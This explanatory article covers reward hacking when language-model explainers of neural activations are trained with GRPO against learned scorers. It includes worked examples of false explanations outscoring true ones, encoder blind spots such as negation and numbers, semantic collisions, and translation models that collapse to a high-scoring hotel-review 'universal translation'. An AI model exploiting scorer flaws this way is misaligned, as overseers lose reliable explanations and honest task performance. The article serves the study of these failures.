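# Reward hacking when explanations of AI models are trained against learned similarity scores

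## How a model is trained to explain another model

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. One of its newer tools is a language model, called the explainer, that takes in the internal state of another model, called the target model, and describes that state in English. Some explainers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which the explainer writes several descriptions, each one gets a numerical score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has a correct description to check against, so training uses a learned score instead. Training can raise that score without improving the descriptions, which is a form of reward hacking.

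### Activations, features and their descriptions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers, usually several thousand, that the model holds at one layer and one token position. It encodes much of what the model has computed so far, but a person can't understand it by looking at the numbers. Examining them one at a time doesn't help much either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection. Researchers therefore look for features, which the survey defines as geometric structures in the space of activations that predict the presence of a concept and causally affect how the model expresses it. In practice, a feature is often a direction. A sparse autoencoder finds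 many such directions by learning to rebuild each activation from a small number of them.

The written explanation of a feature is usually a short label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the normal procedure. A person or a model writes a label for what the inputs that most activate the feature have in common, then tests the label by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other text. A label can pass that test by naming something merely correlated with what the feature does. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a fine-tuned language model writes the explanation from the feature's direction alone, without example inputs.

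Explanations of a whole activation run longer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues prompted their explainer for four or five snippets of text per activation. One of the sample descriptions they prepared for its early training concerns a passage about arrests at the Korean royal court in 1519. The passage breaks off partway through a name, at "Annals of the Jos". According to the description, the dynasty's name needs completing, the story has just moved to the next day's cabinet meeting, and the text is written in the style of a formal chronicle.

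Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, wrote that account from the passage alone, not from an activation, in answer to a prompt about what a language model reading the passage must be "thinking about". It seems a decent account of what a language model would be keeping track of at that point.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, notes that researchers cannot check directly whether an explanation is accurate, because they do not know what an activation encodes. They do have the passage, but by the layer in question the target model may have dropped some of the text and added inferences of its own. Barez and colleagues also warn that some of the concepts a network uses may have no natural human description, in which case a set of reference answers in English could not contain the right one.

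### Training on questions with known answers

Researchers can get around the problem by asking only about things they have planted. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) put an instruction before the target model's prompt, such as to adopt a certain personality. They had a GPT model write questions and answers about the instruction, then fine-tuned a copy of the target model to give those answers when it received the target's activations. This is ordinary supervised learning, in which the training data contain the correct output. They describe collecting such data as a key difficulty of the approach.

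Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, took the same idea much further. An Activation Oracle is a language model whose prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the method adds one of the target model's activations to the oracle's own internal state, after rescaling it to match the size of what is already there. The training set had about a million examples of three sorts:

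- questions about the target model's system prompt (the standing instructions it received before the conversation), taken from LatentQA;
- seven existing classification tasks, reworded as yes-or-no questions such as whether a text is positive in tone;
- prediction of up to 20 tokens before or after the place the activations came from, which any text can supply without hand labelling.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on four auditing tasks, where the aim is to uncover something that fine-tuning has put into a model and that the model does not reveal. On all four, their best oracles matched or beat earlier methods that read model internals, and on three they were the best method of any kind. With models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word but never state it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle had never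 trained on activations from a fine-tuned model.

This training still requires questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this restricts training to a narrow range of cases and leaves the rest to generalization. The known answers also describe the text, while the researcher wants to learn about the target model. Anthropic's account of Activation Oracles gives the hypothetical example of a target model that represents various details about a user but has not inferred from them that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics could learn to make that inference itself. Its answer might then be correct about the user but wrong about what the target model had inferred.

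Reinforcement learning needs only a number for each explanation the explainer writes, not a set of correct explanations, so researchers can apply it to any activation they can extract. The scorer is whatever produces that number.

### Where the score comes from

A scorer can compare the explanation with a reference explanation, a text that the researcher treats as correct. Older scorers, such as ROUGE, count shared words and phrases. Newer ones use an encoder, a model meant to turn texts with similar meanings into similar vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, used rewards of both types to train models that write long answers, where reference answers were easy to get. For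 the Korean passage, the obvious reference would be the description by Claude Opus 4.5, but that description is an educated guess, so even a perfect score would not show that the explanation is correct.

A judge is a language model that grades the explanation, guided by a prompt or by training on human ratings. It can work without a reference and can check a text claim by claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 this way to compare their explainer's statements with the source text, though only to measure errors, not to supply the reward. Because such a judge sees only text and has no access to what the activation encodes, its grade can reflect only how well the explanation fits the source text or how plausible it sounds. Judges may also be biased. Li and colleagues suspect that a preference for long answers inflated some of the grades in their study.

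The third way to score an explanation is to test how well the activation can be reconstructed from it. A second model, the reconstructor, predicts the original vector with no information about it except the explanation. The closer the prediction, the higher the explainer's reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their explainer this way, as half of what they call a natural language autoencoder. This scorer has an advantage over the other two because it needs no reference and uses the target model's actual activation values. Šekrst and Geld object that a good reconstruction shows only that the explanation contains enough information to recover the activation, not that it describes the activation correctly.

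### One training step

Explainers are usually trained on such scores with some variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used GRPO to train their explainers for openly available models. An earlier method, PPO, needs an additional large model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO avoids the need for this model by comparing several outputs for the same input.

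A step begins with one activation. The explainer writes a group of G explanations, and the scorer gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. Each explanation then receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ, where μ is the mean of the rewards and σ = √( (1/G) · Σ (rⱼ − μ)² )

Training makes explanations with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change any token's probability.

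In an invented example, four explanations of the activation at the end of the Korean passage have a mean reward of 0.60. The squared differences from the mean are 0.0004, 0.0004, 0.01 and 0.01, which average 0.0052. The standard deviation is the square root of that average, about 0.072.

| Explanation | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court chronicle; the dynasty's name is half written | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
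| Korean politics; a cabinet meeting comes next | 0.58 | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| A Joseon chronicle; the arrested officials have just died by execution | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.39 |
| Formal English prose about the past | 0.50 | −0.10 | −1.39 |

The explanation that scored 0.70 is false. In the passage, the officials escape immediate execution because the war minister pleads for a consultation first. The word "Joseon" or the dramatic detail may have raised the score, but whatever the reason, the update reinforces this explanation about five times as strongly as the true one that scored 0.62, and it makes the true one that scored 0.58 less likely. In the basic form of GRPO, every token of an explanation receives the same advantage, so the correct "Joseon" and the incorrect "execution" both get 1.39.

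The formula could not have prevented this. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) makes the point for mathematics, where an automatic checker marks each answer. GRPO only receives the rewards and does not determine what is true. This is harmless when the checker is sound, but two properties of the formula start to matter when the scorer is learned.

Each advantage depends only on how an explanation's reward compares with the others in its group. Subtracting 0.30 from all four rewards would not change any advantage, so the best of four bad explanations still gets a positive one. If the scorer gives all four the same reward, every advantage is zero and the explainer learns nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) adds that this holds no matter how many of the outputs were wrong.

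Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. Rewards of 0.602, 0.598, 0.610 and 0.590 give the same advantages as those in the table, although the gaps are a tenth of the size. A small, meaningless difference in scores can therefore affect training as strongly as a large, justified one, at least in a group where nothing else separates the explanations. Some versions reduce this effect. Dr. GRPO, one of the variants that Bay and Yearick analyse, leaves out the division, and the false explanation's advantage would then be 0.10. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the divisor, which matters only when the spread is tiny.

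The last component is the KL penalty, which penalizes the explainer for drifting away from a fixed earlier version of itself. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The earlier version is typically the explainer after its warm start, a round of supervised training on example explanations before reinforcement learning begins. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence for each token as q − ln q − 1, where q is the token's probability under the earlier version divided by its current probability. If training has doubled a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, q is 0.5 and the estimate is about 0.19. *DeepSeekMath* multiplies this by a coefficient of 0.04, giving a penalty of less than 0.008. The penalty is optional, and *AgentMath* omits it to encourage exploration.

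Šekrst and Geld describe the KL penalty as keeping the explainer from drifting into text that a reconstructor can decode but a human reader cannot. The penalty does not test whether an explanation is true. Doubling the probability of "execution" adds exactly as much to the penalty as doubling that of "arrest" from the same starting probability, and a fluent falsehood in the style of the warm start may add almost nothing.

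### What makes an explanation good

So far, "false" has meant false about the passage. Explanations can be good or bad in other ways too, and they are good in one way but bad in another more often than one might expect.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. In one such conversation, the explainer's output kept referring to Russian, starting well before the reply and before any plausible cue in the prompt. These references had little or no support in the source text, but they were probably right about what the activation encoded, because across five such conversations the explanations persistently mentioned the language the model was about to switch to and hardly ever any other foreign language. They were also useful for predicting behaviour, since the model did go on to answer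 in Russian. The researchers later found faulty training data that paired English translations of prompts with untranslated replies, which would account for the language switching. A judge that checked each explanation against the prompt would have penalised the references to Russian, even though they were the most informative part of the explanation.

The imaginary Irish user is the reverse case, where the explanation is true of the user but false of the activation. An explanation can also be useful for prediction without being true of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their explanations helped to predict known facts about a model's input and behaviour. They found that the explanations helped more as training went on, though on one classification test the gain was only from 83% to 86%. The researchers also note that a language model given the full input would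 probably do well on all of these tests. A plain summary of the text might therefore score highly while revealing nothing about the target model's internals. Šekrst and Geld give the example of an explanation that the target model believes it is being tested, when the internal state actually tracks how artificial the prompt looks. The two will rise and fall together in most experiments, so the explanation will predict well despite misdescribing the internal state.

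Of these properties, only truth about the source text can be checked directly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reaches much the same conclusion but divides truths slightly differently, into those about the input, those determined by the hidden state, and those about the model's whole computation, such as what it plans or intends. An observer can verify truths about the input by reading the transcript. Verifying the others requires knowing what information the model holds, which is what the explainer was supposed to provide. Predictive usefulness can be tested experimentally, but, as the examples show, success in such a test doesn't establish what the activation encodes.

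### Reward hacking and ordinary error

Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting its flaws, without the improvement the score was meant to measure. What counts as reward hacking therefore depends on what the score is meant to measure. If a judge's grade is meant to measure how accurately an explanation describes the source text, reward hacking raises the grade without making the explanation more accurate about the text. When a reconstruction score is meant to measure how accurately the explanation describes the activation, reward hacking improves the reconstruction without improving that description.

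Reward hacking is easy to recognise when the explanations become unreadable. In early experiments without a warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some runs degenerate into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. It is harder to spot when the output still looks like an explanation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) used an artificial setting in which the truth was known exactly, and found explainers that used false wording that the reconstruction depended on.

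A weak explainer also makes mistakes, most of which are not reward hacking. It may not yet have learned to interpret activations, or the activation may lack the information it needs, so it guesses. These errors earn no extra reward, and better training should reduce them. But further training makes errors more common when the scorer rewards them too highly. One way to distinguish the two is therefore to track how often a given kind of error occurs as the score rises. In the Anthropic runs, false claims about the source text were frequent, but their rate stayed roughly constant throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning was not directly encouraging them. That is reasonable, though a constant total could hide a shift from errors that earn no extra reward to errors that do.

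By this standard, the false explanation in the worked example was an ordinary mistake when the explainer first wrote it, though it happened to score well. The explainer sampled four texts, and the update made the highest-scoring one more likely. If many such updates teach the explainer to add dramatic details because they raise the score, the behavior becomes reward hacking. This can happen without the explainer having any intent or even an internal representation of the scorer.

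## Rewarding similarity to a reference text, and what encoders fail to see

In the worked example, the explanation with the invented execution earned the highest reward. A scorer that compares embeddings could easily produce that result. The false explanation has the right dynasty, kind of text and people, which is most of what a good reference explanation would contain, so the wrong claim about the officials' fate may lower the score very little. The size of the drop depends on how the scorer turns two texts into one number.

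### Three ways to compare two texts

An encoder reads a text and produces one vector for each token, with values that depend on the surrounding words. A sentence embedding condenses these into a single vector, for instance by averaging them or by keeping only the last one. If u is the embedding of the generated explanation and v that of the reference explanation, the embedding similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

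where u · v is the sum of the products of corresponding entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The encoder processes each text separately, so the comparison can use only what survives in two lists of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers.

BERTScore, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, skips the condensing step and compares the token vectors themselves. It pairs each token of the reference with the most similar token of the generated text and averages these similarities, which gives the recall R. Pairing in the other direction gives the precision P. With reference vectors x₁ to xₘ and generated vectors y₁ to yₙ, all scaled to length 1:

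R = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

P = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Recall falls when the explanation leaves out something in the reference, and precision falls when it adds something. But a single wrong word barely lowers the score of a long text. If a 100-token explanation copies the reference except for one false word, and that word has a similarity of 0.8 to the one it replaced, F1 is about 0.998. Word order affects the score only because the token vectors reflect some of the context. "The minister warned the king" and "the king warned the minister" contain the same tokens, so without that context their score would be 1.

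PrefBERT, a model with 150 million parameters that Li and colleagues trained to score long answers, takes the reference, a separator and the generated answer as one string, so it can relate a claim in one text to the corresponding claim in the other while it processes them. A final layer turns the resulting vector h into a score, σ(w · h + b), where w and b are learned and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The training data were about 19,000 pairs of reference and answer with quality ratings from 1 to 5, so the score is a predicted rating rather than a measure of similarity. PrefBERT can in principle learn that a "not" reverses a claim, but it can also learn to reward anything else the raters liked.

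When a 3-billion-parameter model was trained using GRPO with PrefBERT as the reward, the share of its answers that human annotators rated 4 or higher rose from 38% to 51%, compared with a rise to only 41% with BERTScore. The annotators were four of the authors, who didn't know which model had written which answer. Training with PrefBERT also raised the share of answers with Markdown formatting from 29% to 81%, so the reward changed the look of the answers as well as their content.

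GPT-4's average grade for a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 3.21 to 2.47 out of 5 after training on BERTScore. Supervised training on the same references lowered the average to 2.57, and about a third of these references were casual answers from Reddit. So BERTScore may have worked as intended and pulled the model towards references that weren't very good.

### A training run on embedding similarity

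*Shaping Explanations* (Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues, 2025) used embedding similarity as a GRPO reward for worked solutions to multiple-choice questions from the entrance exam for Italian medical schools. The references were solutions by human tutors. This is a much easier setting than explaining model internals, because experts wrote the references and a program can check the final answers.

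The researchers took a model with 8 billion parameters, trained it on textbooks and then on exam questions with the tutors' solutions, and finished with 1,000 steps of GRPO in groups of six. The reward was the plain sum of four parts:

- the similarity between the generated explanation and the tutor's;
- 1 point for the correct final answer;
- 1 point for putting the explanation and the answer inside the required tags;
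- a reward for writing some reasoning before the explanation.

Pappone and colleagues found that cosine similarity was high between explanations in general, whatever they were about. To correct for this, they averaged the embeddings of randomly chosen texts from their dataset and subtracted each explanation's similarity to that average. They then multiplied by 4, to spread the result over a range from about 0 to 1:

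similarity reward = 4 × [cos(v_generated, v_tutor) − cos(v_generated, v_average)]

The subtracted number depends on the embedding of the generated explanation, so it differs among the six explanations in a group and can change which one earns the highest reward. If it were the same for all six, it would have no effect, because GRPO already subtracts the group's mean reward. With the correction, an explanation earns reward both for resembling the tutor's and for being unlike a typical explanation.

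Oddly, this means an exact copy of the tutor's explanation no longer gets the highest possible reward. Suppose the tutor's explanation has a similarity of 0.80 to the average text. A perfect copy earns 4 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.80. An explanation with a similarity of 0.97 to the tutor's and 0.73 to the average earns 4 × (0.97 − 0.73) = 0.96. A model could perhaps earn this higher reward by exaggerating whatever sets the tutor's text apart, such as its rarest technical terms. It is unknown whether anything like this happened in the actual runs.

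The factor of 4 would cancel if similarity were the only reward, because GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. In a sum of several rewards, the factor determines how much similarity counts. It makes the full range of similarity count about as much as a correct answer, rather than about a quarter as much. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, trained a model to speak as film characters, with BERTScore as one of four rewards. They instead normalized each reward within the group before adding them up, so its original scale made no difference. The drawback is that a narrow spread of BERTScores within a group, such as 0.86 to 0.88, then has about as much influence as a spread from 0 to 1 in another reward.

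To compare the trained models, Pappone and colleagues had three other language models choose the better of two anonymous explanations, and converted the choices into Elo ratings. The model trained with embedding similarity as its reward scored 1554, compared with 1507 for ROUGE, 1481 for a language-model judge, and 1467 for the baseline model. On the usual Elo scale, the lead of embedding similarity over the baseline corresponds to winning about 62% of comparisons. About 58% of answers were correct whichever reward was used, up from 46.5% for the baseline.

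So 1,000 steps of training on embedding similarity can improve explanations, according to judges that took no part in the training. This is weak evidence about false claims, because the judges were all language models and they weighed logical soundness together with clarity, completeness and focus. An explanation could therefore win on style despite an error. Pappone and colleagues acknowledge that a model could still game the reward in ways they hadn't foreseen.

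### Why the topic earns more than the truth

A toy case shows what high similarity between unrelated texts does to the reward. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and is made up of a component s that is the same for all texts and a component w that depends on the text. The shared component accounts for 80% of the squared length:

e = √0.8 · s + √0.2 · w

where s and w also have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The similarity between two texts is then 0.8 + 0.2 × (w₁ · w₂).

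| Text compared with the reference | w₁ · w₂ | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 0 | 0.80 |
| Right topic, with a false claim | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Correct paraphrase | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Getting the topic right raises the score by 0.18, and getting the claim right as well raises it by another 0.01. Subtracting the shared 0.80 from every score would not change either gain. The correction by Pappone and colleagues would have no effect here, because every text is equally similar to the average text.

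If a GRPO group contains the false explanation, the correct one and two unrelated texts, the unrelated texts each get an advantage of about −1.00, the false explanation gets 0.95 and the correct one gets 1.05. The update therefore reinforces the false explanation nearly as strongly as the correct one.

The reward is better at separating true explanations from false ones once the explainer has learned to stay on topic. If every false explanation in a group scores 0.98 and every true one scores 0.99, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the gap, and the true ones are clearly favored. But wording also affects similarity. Suppose it shifts each score at random, with a standard deviation of 0.03. A false explanation then beats a true one about 41% of the time. Training can still work, because this noise averages out over many updates and true explanations keep a slight edge. The more serious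 problem is a systematic effect of wording, where false explanations with the right phrasing reliably beat true ones with different phrasing. Tests of encoders suggest that the effect often is systematic.

### Differences that barely affect the score

*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tested an 80-million-parameter encoder on 8,327 sets of three texts: an original, a near-copy with one fact changed, and a rewrite with the same facts in different words. In one set, the original describes charged particles near a magnesium surface, and the near-copy changes the metal to beryllium. The near-copies had an average similarity of 0.99 to the originals, and the rewrites averaged 0.83. The near-copy scored higher than the rewrite in 99.6% of the sets.

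The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals on average, and the encoder scored the longest ones lowest. But in the quarter of sets where the rewrites were expanded least, the false texts still scored an average of 0.12 higher.

Part of the explanation is that reversing a statement usually takes a word or two, whereas restating it in fresh language replaces most of the words. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) measured word overlap as the number of words two texts share, divided by the number of different words across both. It was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for faithful rewrites. Frias also audited software that uses cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. The software flagged none of 56 changes in meaning, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer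 the study drug", which had a similarity of 0.96.

Frias then ran a fairer test, in which the reversals and the paraphrases shared about equally many words with the original. The best two of nine encoder setups scored a randomly chosen paraphrase higher than a randomly chosen reversal between 79% and 90% of the time, depending on the task. These figures are rough, with only ten pairs of each kind per task, but they are evidence against the common belief that embeddings can't represent negation at all. A reversal does lower the better encoders' scores, but word overlap has a larger effect.

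Which test better resembles an explainer's training depends on what the explainer writes. If all the explanations in a group share about the same number of words with the reference, a good encoder should tend to score the true ones higher. But training can also change the wording. References from a single source usually share stock phrases and a fixed format, and an explainer that adopts these will score higher even when its claims are no more accurate.

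In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of error by making controlled changes to sentences and testing 29 encoders on them. An encoder made a mistake if it scored the altered sentence at least as high as a correct paraphrase.

| Change | Example | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite word | "good" becomes "bad" | 31.0% |
| Negation | "approve" becomes "not approve" | 29.2% |
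| Swapped roles | the snake bites the tiger; the tiger bites the snake | 20.8% |
| Missing detail | the snake bites the tiger; the snake bites | 10.3% |
| More general word | "snake" becomes "animal" | 8.7% |

A year later, in *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) found that negation had become the easiest of these changes to detect, while swapped roles and opposites were harder. They compared English sentences with translations into other languages, so a false sentence gained little from sharing words with the translation, which may explain some of the difference. Larger encoders built from text-generating models did no better than small ones. Accuracy was also 15% to 16% lower for paragraphs with only one changed sentence than for single sentences. This is a problem for explanations of activations, which often contain several snippets of text, each making a different claim.

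Encoders are particularly weak with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 encoders on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, with two possible answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. Across the encoders, the correct answer was the closer match 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This task requires comparing quantities, which is harder than detecting a changed number. But changed quantities were also among the errors that the software in Frias's audit handled worst, along with weakening "must" to "should".

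Harmless changes, on the other hand, can lower scores a lot. In *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026), rewriting the test texts in another style lowered the average score of three encoders from 70.5 to 67.3 or 64.6, depending on which language model rewrote them. Making the texts longer lowered it by about 3 or 4 points. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research funding gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) tested this more systematically and found that some encoders could not separate harmless insertions from negations, although others could.

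The encoder that Pappone and colleagues used is unlikely to be an exception. They call it "qwen3-0.6B", which probably means Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B or a close relative. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) tested how well the embeddings from more than 25 off-the-shelf encoders reflect formal relations between concepts. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B came first among them but got only 57% of the hard cases right, and versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters did slightly worse.

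### Whether better encoders would help

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes encoders' problem with negation to how they learn. Encoders derive a word's representation from the words around it, and opposites tend to appear in the same contexts. For example, a text about officials and a king may contain "arrested" or "released" with much the same words on either side.

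The embedding may still contain the information. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined encoders that match texts with images and found that adding "not" to a phrase moved the phrase's embedding by about 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction. The similarity score didn't capture this shift well. If the same holds for comparisons between texts, a scorer that combines the two embeddings differently might do better without a new encoder.

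Another option is to retrain the encoder to rank accurate rewrites above false near-copies. When Adeola did this, the share of correct rankings rose from 0.4% to 29%, but the encoder still ranked the false text higher most of the time. Retraining also reduced the correlation between the encoder's scores and expert ratings of factual consistency on a set of news summaries, from 0.21 to 0.02. Adeola thinks this is probably because the retrained encoder penalizes omissions, and a summary has to omit most of its source. A short explanation of an activation also has to leave things out.

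Other repairs have looked better on familiar text. In *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?*, fine-tuning raised one encoder's accuracy from 64% to nearly 99%. But Frias's attempt at a repair suggests that such gains may not carry over to unfamiliar text. Frias fitted a rule combining cosine similarity and word overlap to one set of texts, then tested it unchanged on two others. Its balanced accuracy was 75% on a set from Frias's own project, but only 53% on a set from an isolated writing session with no access to the project's texts, where guessing would give 50%. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the explainer's writing, so a scorer for explanations has to work on text unlike its training data.

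### Unrelated texts with similar embeddings

The errors described so far leave the topic intact. *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (2020) demonstrated a more extreme error, in which a model treats unrelated texts as equivalent. Such a pair is called a semantic collision. It is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, in which a barely noticeable change to the input leads to a very different output. The researchers searched for collisions using gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would affect the score. They found collisions for models that detect paraphrases, retrieve documents, suggest replies and summarize text. In a related attack on search systems, called retrieval poisoning, someone plants a text in a document collection so that it comes up for queries it doesn't answer.

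Collisions are possible because an encoder has to map an unlimited number of texts to vectors of a fixed size. The encoder Adeola tested represents any text, from a sentence to a page, with 320 numbers. Training arranges these vectors sensibly for text like the training data, which is mostly ordinary sentences, but does little to prevent a strange sequence of words from having an embedding close to that of a sensible one.

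A text optimized against one encoder exploits the details of that encoder's weights. It may or may not work on another encoder, so each pair has to be tested. Weaknesses that arise from ordinary language and common training methods are likely to transfer much better. All nine setups in Frias's study responded strongly to word overlap. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, found several biases that were common among encoders for document search. These encoders gave higher scores to short documents, to documents with the relevant sentence at the start, and to documents that repeated the name in the query or spelled it exactly the same way. If several encoders share a bias, averaging their scores in an ensemble won't remove it.

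GRPO doesn't use the scorer's gradients and can only reinforce what the explainer happens to write, so it is unlikely to reach a meaningless collision from a fluent starting point, especially with a KL penalty. It can find readable exploits much more easily. Fayyaz and colleagues combined several of the biases in documents that consisted of names and ordinary sentences and didn't contain the answer to the query. Given a choice between these and documents that did contain it, even the best encoders chose the right document less than 10% of the time. An explainer could approach this kind of text in small steps, for instance by moving the likely topic to the front and then repeating its key terms. Each step could raise the score a little, so GRPO could reinforce it.

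Li and colleagues observed reward hacking with another type of scorer, a reward model that uses no reference text. Longer answers scored higher, and by step 60 the model in training was already reaching the maximum length of 1,024 tokens. Its answers averaged 710 words, versus 258 for the model trained with PrefBERT. Human annotators rated these answers 2.55 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.21 for the model before training. Reference-based scorers are vulnerable too. Training on the translation metric BLEURT produced "universal translations" that score well regardless of the source text.

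### When the reference itself is wrong

Reference explanations for sparse autoencoder features are usually machine-written. Language models write the ones on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. To judge whether these explanations could be used for training, *SAEVerbalizer* manually checked 200 randomly chosen features from one layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the most strongly activating texts had no clear pattern in common. Of the other 45, the explanation was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22, so only 11.5% of the 200 features had both a clear pattern and an accurate explanation. The figure may differ for other layers and autoencoders, but an explainer that matched these references perfectly would mostly be learning to repeat bad labels.

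*SAEVerbalizer* therefore relies on heavy filtering. A Qwen3 language model graded each feature on how consistent its activating texts were and how specific its explanation was, and checked whether the explanation fitted each text. After a rough first pass, a feature had to score at least 4 out of 5 on both scales, and its explanation had to fit at least 87.5% of the texts, to qualify for training. The strictest test sets required 5 out of 5. The researchers checked 50 of the remaining pairs of features and explanations and found them generally sound.

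The filter removes explanations that clearly don't fit the evidence. It can't remove an explanation that fits the texts but describes something merely correlated with what the feature does, because it checks each explanation against the same texts the explanation came from. It also discards the features without a clear pattern, which made up most of the sample, so the explainer never trains on them.

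On the filtered test sets, the best explainer agreed with the reference for 52% to 81% of features. The same Qwen3 model judged agreement under lenient instructions, which allowed an explanation to be broader or narrower than the reference, or just closely associated with it. The researchers point out that agreement doesn't establish that an explanation is correct.

An explanation that disagrees with the reference isn't necessarily wrong. For one feature, the Neuronpedia reference was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and the explainer's answer was "forever". The feature's strongest activations were consistently on the word "forever", in all sorts of contexts, so the explainer's answer was more precise. *SAEVerbalizer* used supervised training, but if it had used plain cosine similarity as a reward, that answer would have scored lower than a copy of the reference.

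## What happened when text generators were trained on quality metrics

Only a few groups have published runs that train explainers of model internals on learned scores, but researchers in translation, summarization and captioning have trained models on quality scores for about a decade. They also have people who can compare the output with the source and judge how good it is, which explainer research lacks.

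### Translation models trained on BLEURT and BARTScore

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, tested translation metrics by training models on them and looking at what the models learned to write. They first trained small translation models on human translations, in both directions between English and German, Chinese and Finnish. Then they fine-tuned each model with minimum risk training, which, like GRPO, needs only a number for each output. The risk is the expected cost of the model's translations:

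R(θ) = Σ Σ P(ŷ | x; θ) · Δ(ŷ, y)

The outer sum runs over the training pairs of a source sentence x and a reference translation y, and the inner sum runs over possible translations ŷ. P is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives to ŷ. The loss Δ is low when the metric's score is high. Nobody can list every possible translation, so the researchers searched for highly probable outputs and used 12 candidates per sentence.

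The usual implementation rescales the candidates' probabilities so that they add up to 1. If Qᵢ is the rescaled probability of candidate i, Δᵢ its cost, and R the average cost for that sentence, weighted by Q, then

∂R / ∂ log Pᵢ = Qᵢ (Δᵢ − R)

As in GRPO, training therefore makes a candidate more likely if it does better than average. The factor Qᵢ makes the process self-reinforcing. Suppose a bad translation has a loss of 0.13, because the metric overrates it, and all the others have a loss of 0.25. When the bad one has 1% of the probability, the push towards it is about 0.0012. At 30%, the push is about 0.025, which is 21 times as strong.

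The study covered six metrics. BLEU counts matching word sequences, and BERTScore compares token vectors. BARTScore measures the probability that the language model BART assigns to one text given another. BLEURT, COMET and UniTE are models trained to predict human ratings. Training on BLEU or BERTScore had little effect. COMET and UniTE improved together, usually while BLEU fell somewhat. The results of training on BLEURT varied greatly with the direction of translation. The table gives the relative changes at the point where BLEURT was highest. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

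| Direction | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +15.0% | −100% | −435% | 5,750 |
| English to Chinese | +29.0% | −96.8% | −349% | 3,500 |
| English to Finnish | +2.2% | −51.2% | −8.0% | 1,400 |
| German to English | +0.4% | −1.3% | +2.6% | 100 |
| Chinese to English | +1.7% | −7.1% | +12.0% | 550 |
| Finnish to English | +0.3% | −3.7% | +1.0% | 250 |

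Anyone watching only BLEURT would have picked the two worst runs as the most successful.

The English-to-German model had largely stopped translating. Its two most frequent outputs, which differed only in one capital letter, praised a hotel's location and obliging staff in clumsy German. Together they made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation, because it scores highly against any reference. BLEURT scores mostly lie between 0 and 1, and the hotel review got 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you."

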